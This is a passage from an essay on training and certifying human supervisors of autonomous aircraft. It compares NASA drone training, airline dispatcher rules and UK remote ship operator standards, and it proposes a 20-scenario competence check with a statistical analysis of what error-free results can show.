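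In the first and last scenarios, trainees had to use an independent source for the drone's position. The scenarios came in random order, but each contained an emergency, so trainees could expect something to go wrong.

All five trainees passed, and none had to repeat a scenario more than once. An instructor judged each trainee's competence by their decisions, confidence, communication, procedures and the outcome. Confidence meant carrying out the instructor's commands without hesitation or error. Doing so may show that someone can use the controls, but a supervisor also needs the confidence to disagree.

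The researchers recorded eye movements, mouse clicks, spoken thoughts and questionnaire answers, but the paper reports no results from them. They acknowledge that relying on an instructor's subjective judgement is a limitation, and call for objective measures, tests before and after training, a control group, and studies of whether the learning lasts and transfers to other conditions. Without these, the five passes mainly show that the course was feasible.

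The instructors observed that trainees often forgot parts of earlier sessions after a gap of two to three weeks, and were noticeably less able to absorb new information after about four hours. The forgetting concerned newly learned material, so it is a reason to avoid long gaps between sessions in an initial course, but it doesn't show that an experienced supervisor needs a refresher every two weeks.

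NASA's operators must also meet a 90-day currency requirement. If routine flights were enough to satisfy it, an operator could stay current without repeating any of the nine emergencies.

The course applies best to a supervisor of one cargo drone. The trainees handled a single aircraft with no passengers, and they had a range safety officer and people monitoring the radar and traffic. They also practised manual control from the workstation, which a supervisor of fully autonomous aircraft can skip.

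### What dispatchers and ship operators must keep

US airline dispatchers already share responsibility for flights they can't steer. Under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning a flight. The dispatcher then monitors its progress and must cancel or re-plan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain believes it can't continue safely.

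Dispatchers must know about weather, navigation, air traffic control, aircraft performance, flight planning and emergency procedures. Their initial and recurrent training both include a competence check on these subjects. For each group of aircraft they dispatch, they must also have spent at least five hours in the previous 12 months observing airline operations from the flight deck. Time in an approved simulator can count instead. The airline must also confirm that dispatchers know the operating procedures for the part of the network they handle. A similar rule would be sensible for supervisors who oversee aircraft in regions they don't know well.

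The comparison with dispatchers is weakest in an emergency. A dispatcher advises a captain who can see the weather, question the advice and fly the aircraft, while a supervisor sends commands to software. Dispatchers also usually have more time than the one or two minutes a battery aircraft may allow. The rules for the dispatcher competence check specify subjects but set no number of scenarios or acceptable error rate, so passing it would not show that someone can divert three air taxis in time.

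Familiarisation flights are harder to adapt, because a fully autonomous aircraft has no crew to observe. Supervisors could instead spend a day at a landing site, which would show them what the cameras miss, or an hour with the engineers who write the contingency rules, which might replace some of what dispatchers learn from pilots. There is no evidence yet that either works.

The UK's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* covers people who operate ships from a control centre on shore. Its competency tables match the systems knowledge a supervisor needs more closely than the dispatcher rules do. Operators must recognise when to intervene in automated functions, know what to do when connectivity fails, and judge whether the information reaching them is reliable. They must also follow procedures for software updates and identify which version is in use.

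Much of the framework concerns the "safe state" that a ship enters when it can't continue normally. The operator has to know when the ship should enter this state, recognise when it has, monitor its position and recover it afterwards. This is a good model for teaching what an aircraft does after a lost link, except that an aircraft in a hold is using up its energy, whereas a ship can often stop and wait.

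The same difference affects another requirement, that operators should not act on "scanty information". This is good advice when there is time to find out more, but a supervisor with 40 seconds to divert an aircraft may have to act on whatever information is available.

Ship operators also have to steer, keep a heading at slow speed and berth the vessel remotely, so the tables describe a job that still includes manual control. They are also a weak test of competence. For each item, the operator may demonstrate competence through one or more of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination, so an examination alone could be enough for recognising when to intervene. The criteria use words such as "correctly" and "promptly" but set no limits on errors or response time, and the tables have no column for how often an operator must demonstrate the competence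 again.

### Why supervisors can't grade themselves

Asking supervisors which skills they need to practise would be cheaper, and Lubold and colleagues see some value in such self-assessment. But they found that what pilots thought they had done did not always match what they had done. One pilot who had been away for more than a year realised that they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

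Workload ratings were not much help either. Pilots who had been away longest did not report a significantly higher workload than those still flying, but they made 64% less social conversation. The researchers suspect that some of them were mildly overloaded, though with eight people in each group, those who had been away may just have been less talkative.

Gillen (2010) found a similar gap in manual flying. Thirty airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled at instrument flying, but their performance on all five test manoeuvres was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Supervisors don't need that skill, so the finding matters here only as evidence about self-assessment.

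The NASA course is closer to a supervisor's work. Revesz and colleagues report that overconfident trainees were often those who had flown recently and frequently. These trainees rushed, sometimes skipped steps, and misunderstood some systems or understood them only superficially. An employer that excused its busiest supervisors from refresher training might therefore excuse people who need it.

Self-assessment can still be part of the training. Lubold and colleagues suggest structured video replay and debriefing, which would be easy to arrange because the supervisor's whole job happens on a screen. Before seeing the replay, supervisors could write down what they noticed and predict their score. A large gap between the predicted and actual scores would show that they had misjudged their performance, which a pass mark alone would not show.

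### A sample check

Even airlines have no established test that could be adapted for supervisors. AVweb's *Embry-Riddle Doing $1 Million Pilot Skills Study* reports an FAA grant to develop a reliable way to assess pilots' hand-flying and decision-making together. A check for supervisors should be simpler because it can leave out the hand-flying.

The following design uses 20 simulated scenarios of about 12 minutes, each with three aircraft. Each scenario produces one result per competence:

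| Competence | What the supervisor does | Observable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Systems knowledge | Predicts one aircraft's next change of state while the simulation is frozen | The action is correct and the time is within one minute |
| Airspace awareness | Briefs from memory with the screen blank | Every fact that could change the next decision is correct |
| Judgement | Accepts or rejects a plan proposed by the automation | The decision matches the answer agreed in advance |
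| Contingency decision-making | Responds to a developing problem after the simulation resumes | An acceptable command reaches the right aircraft before the latest decision time, and the supervisor confirms that it has complied |

Eight of the 20 proposed plans contain a fault, and the supervisor doesn't know how many to expect. In a few scenarios the apparent problem resolves itself, and the right response is to leave the aircraft alone until the deadline has passed.

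A panel agrees on the acceptable answers before anyone takes the check. A question may have more than one, as with the pilots who reasonably went north or south around the same storm. The assessor should not have trained the supervisor, and the panel should include people who do not work for the aircraft's developer.

Freezing the simulation to ask questions can affect the result, because a question about wind may remind the supervisor to check it. Asking the same questions every time, before the problem appears, would reduce this effect. Twenty scenarios would take four hours without breaks, so splitting them into two sessions on different days would be better.

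The record should list the first scenario's result separately. If performance improves as people warm up, an average over 20 scenarios will overstate how well a supervisor who starts badly would handle a real emergency, where there is no warm-up.

The remedy for a failed item should fit the error. A supervisor who applies last month's battery rule needs to learn the new one before going back on duty, while someone who knows the rule but misses the deadline needs more timed practice.

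### What 20 scenarios without an error can show

Suppose a supervisor makes no errors on one of these measures. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors in different scenarios are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a supervisor with a perfect score could still get about one in seven such scenarios wrong. The table shows how often people with different true error rates would get that score.

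| True error rate | Chance of 20 scenarios without an error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |

Requiring a perfect score would also fail a third of the supervisors whose true error rate is only 2%. Allowing one error would pass 94% of them, but someone who passed with one error could have a true error rate of up to about 22%.

Showing a lower error rate takes many more scenarios. A supervisor must complete 59 without an error to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At 12 minutes each, 299 scenarios would take about 60 hours. Each scenario in the sample check tests all four competencies because dividing 20 scenarios among them would leave only five for each, and five correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

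Judgement is the hardest competency to measure, because missed faults and needless interventions are different errors. A supervisor who catches the faults in all eight flawed plans could still miss up to 31% of faults overall, and one who accepts all 12 sound plans could still intervene needlessly on up to 22% of such plans. No practical annual check could distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, the difference that mattered in the earlier example.

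Comparing a supervisor's error counts from year to year cannot reliably detect a modest decline in skill. If a supervisor makes no errors one year and three the next, skill decay is a possible explanation. But if the supervisor's skill had not changed, and each of the three errors was equally likely to fall in either year, all three would fall in the second year about 12% of the time.

Results from live exercises can add to the evidence. With one prediction per shift over 220 shifts a year, 11 errors would suggest a true error rate of roughly 3% to 9%. But most of those predictions would be about routine flights, so they can't replace scenarios with a lost link or a closed pad.

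An operator can also combine its supervisors' results. If 15 people each complete 20 scenarios without an error, the 300 results suggest that their average error rate is below about 1%. That is fairly good evidence about the training programme, although an individual supervisor could still have an error rate close to 14%.

All of these figures assume that the scenarios fairly represent the situations a supervisor will face, and that nobody has heard the answers from a colleague. New scenarios each year would deal with the problem of shared answers. Making the scenarios representative is harder, because the panel can only write about failures that somebody has already thought of.
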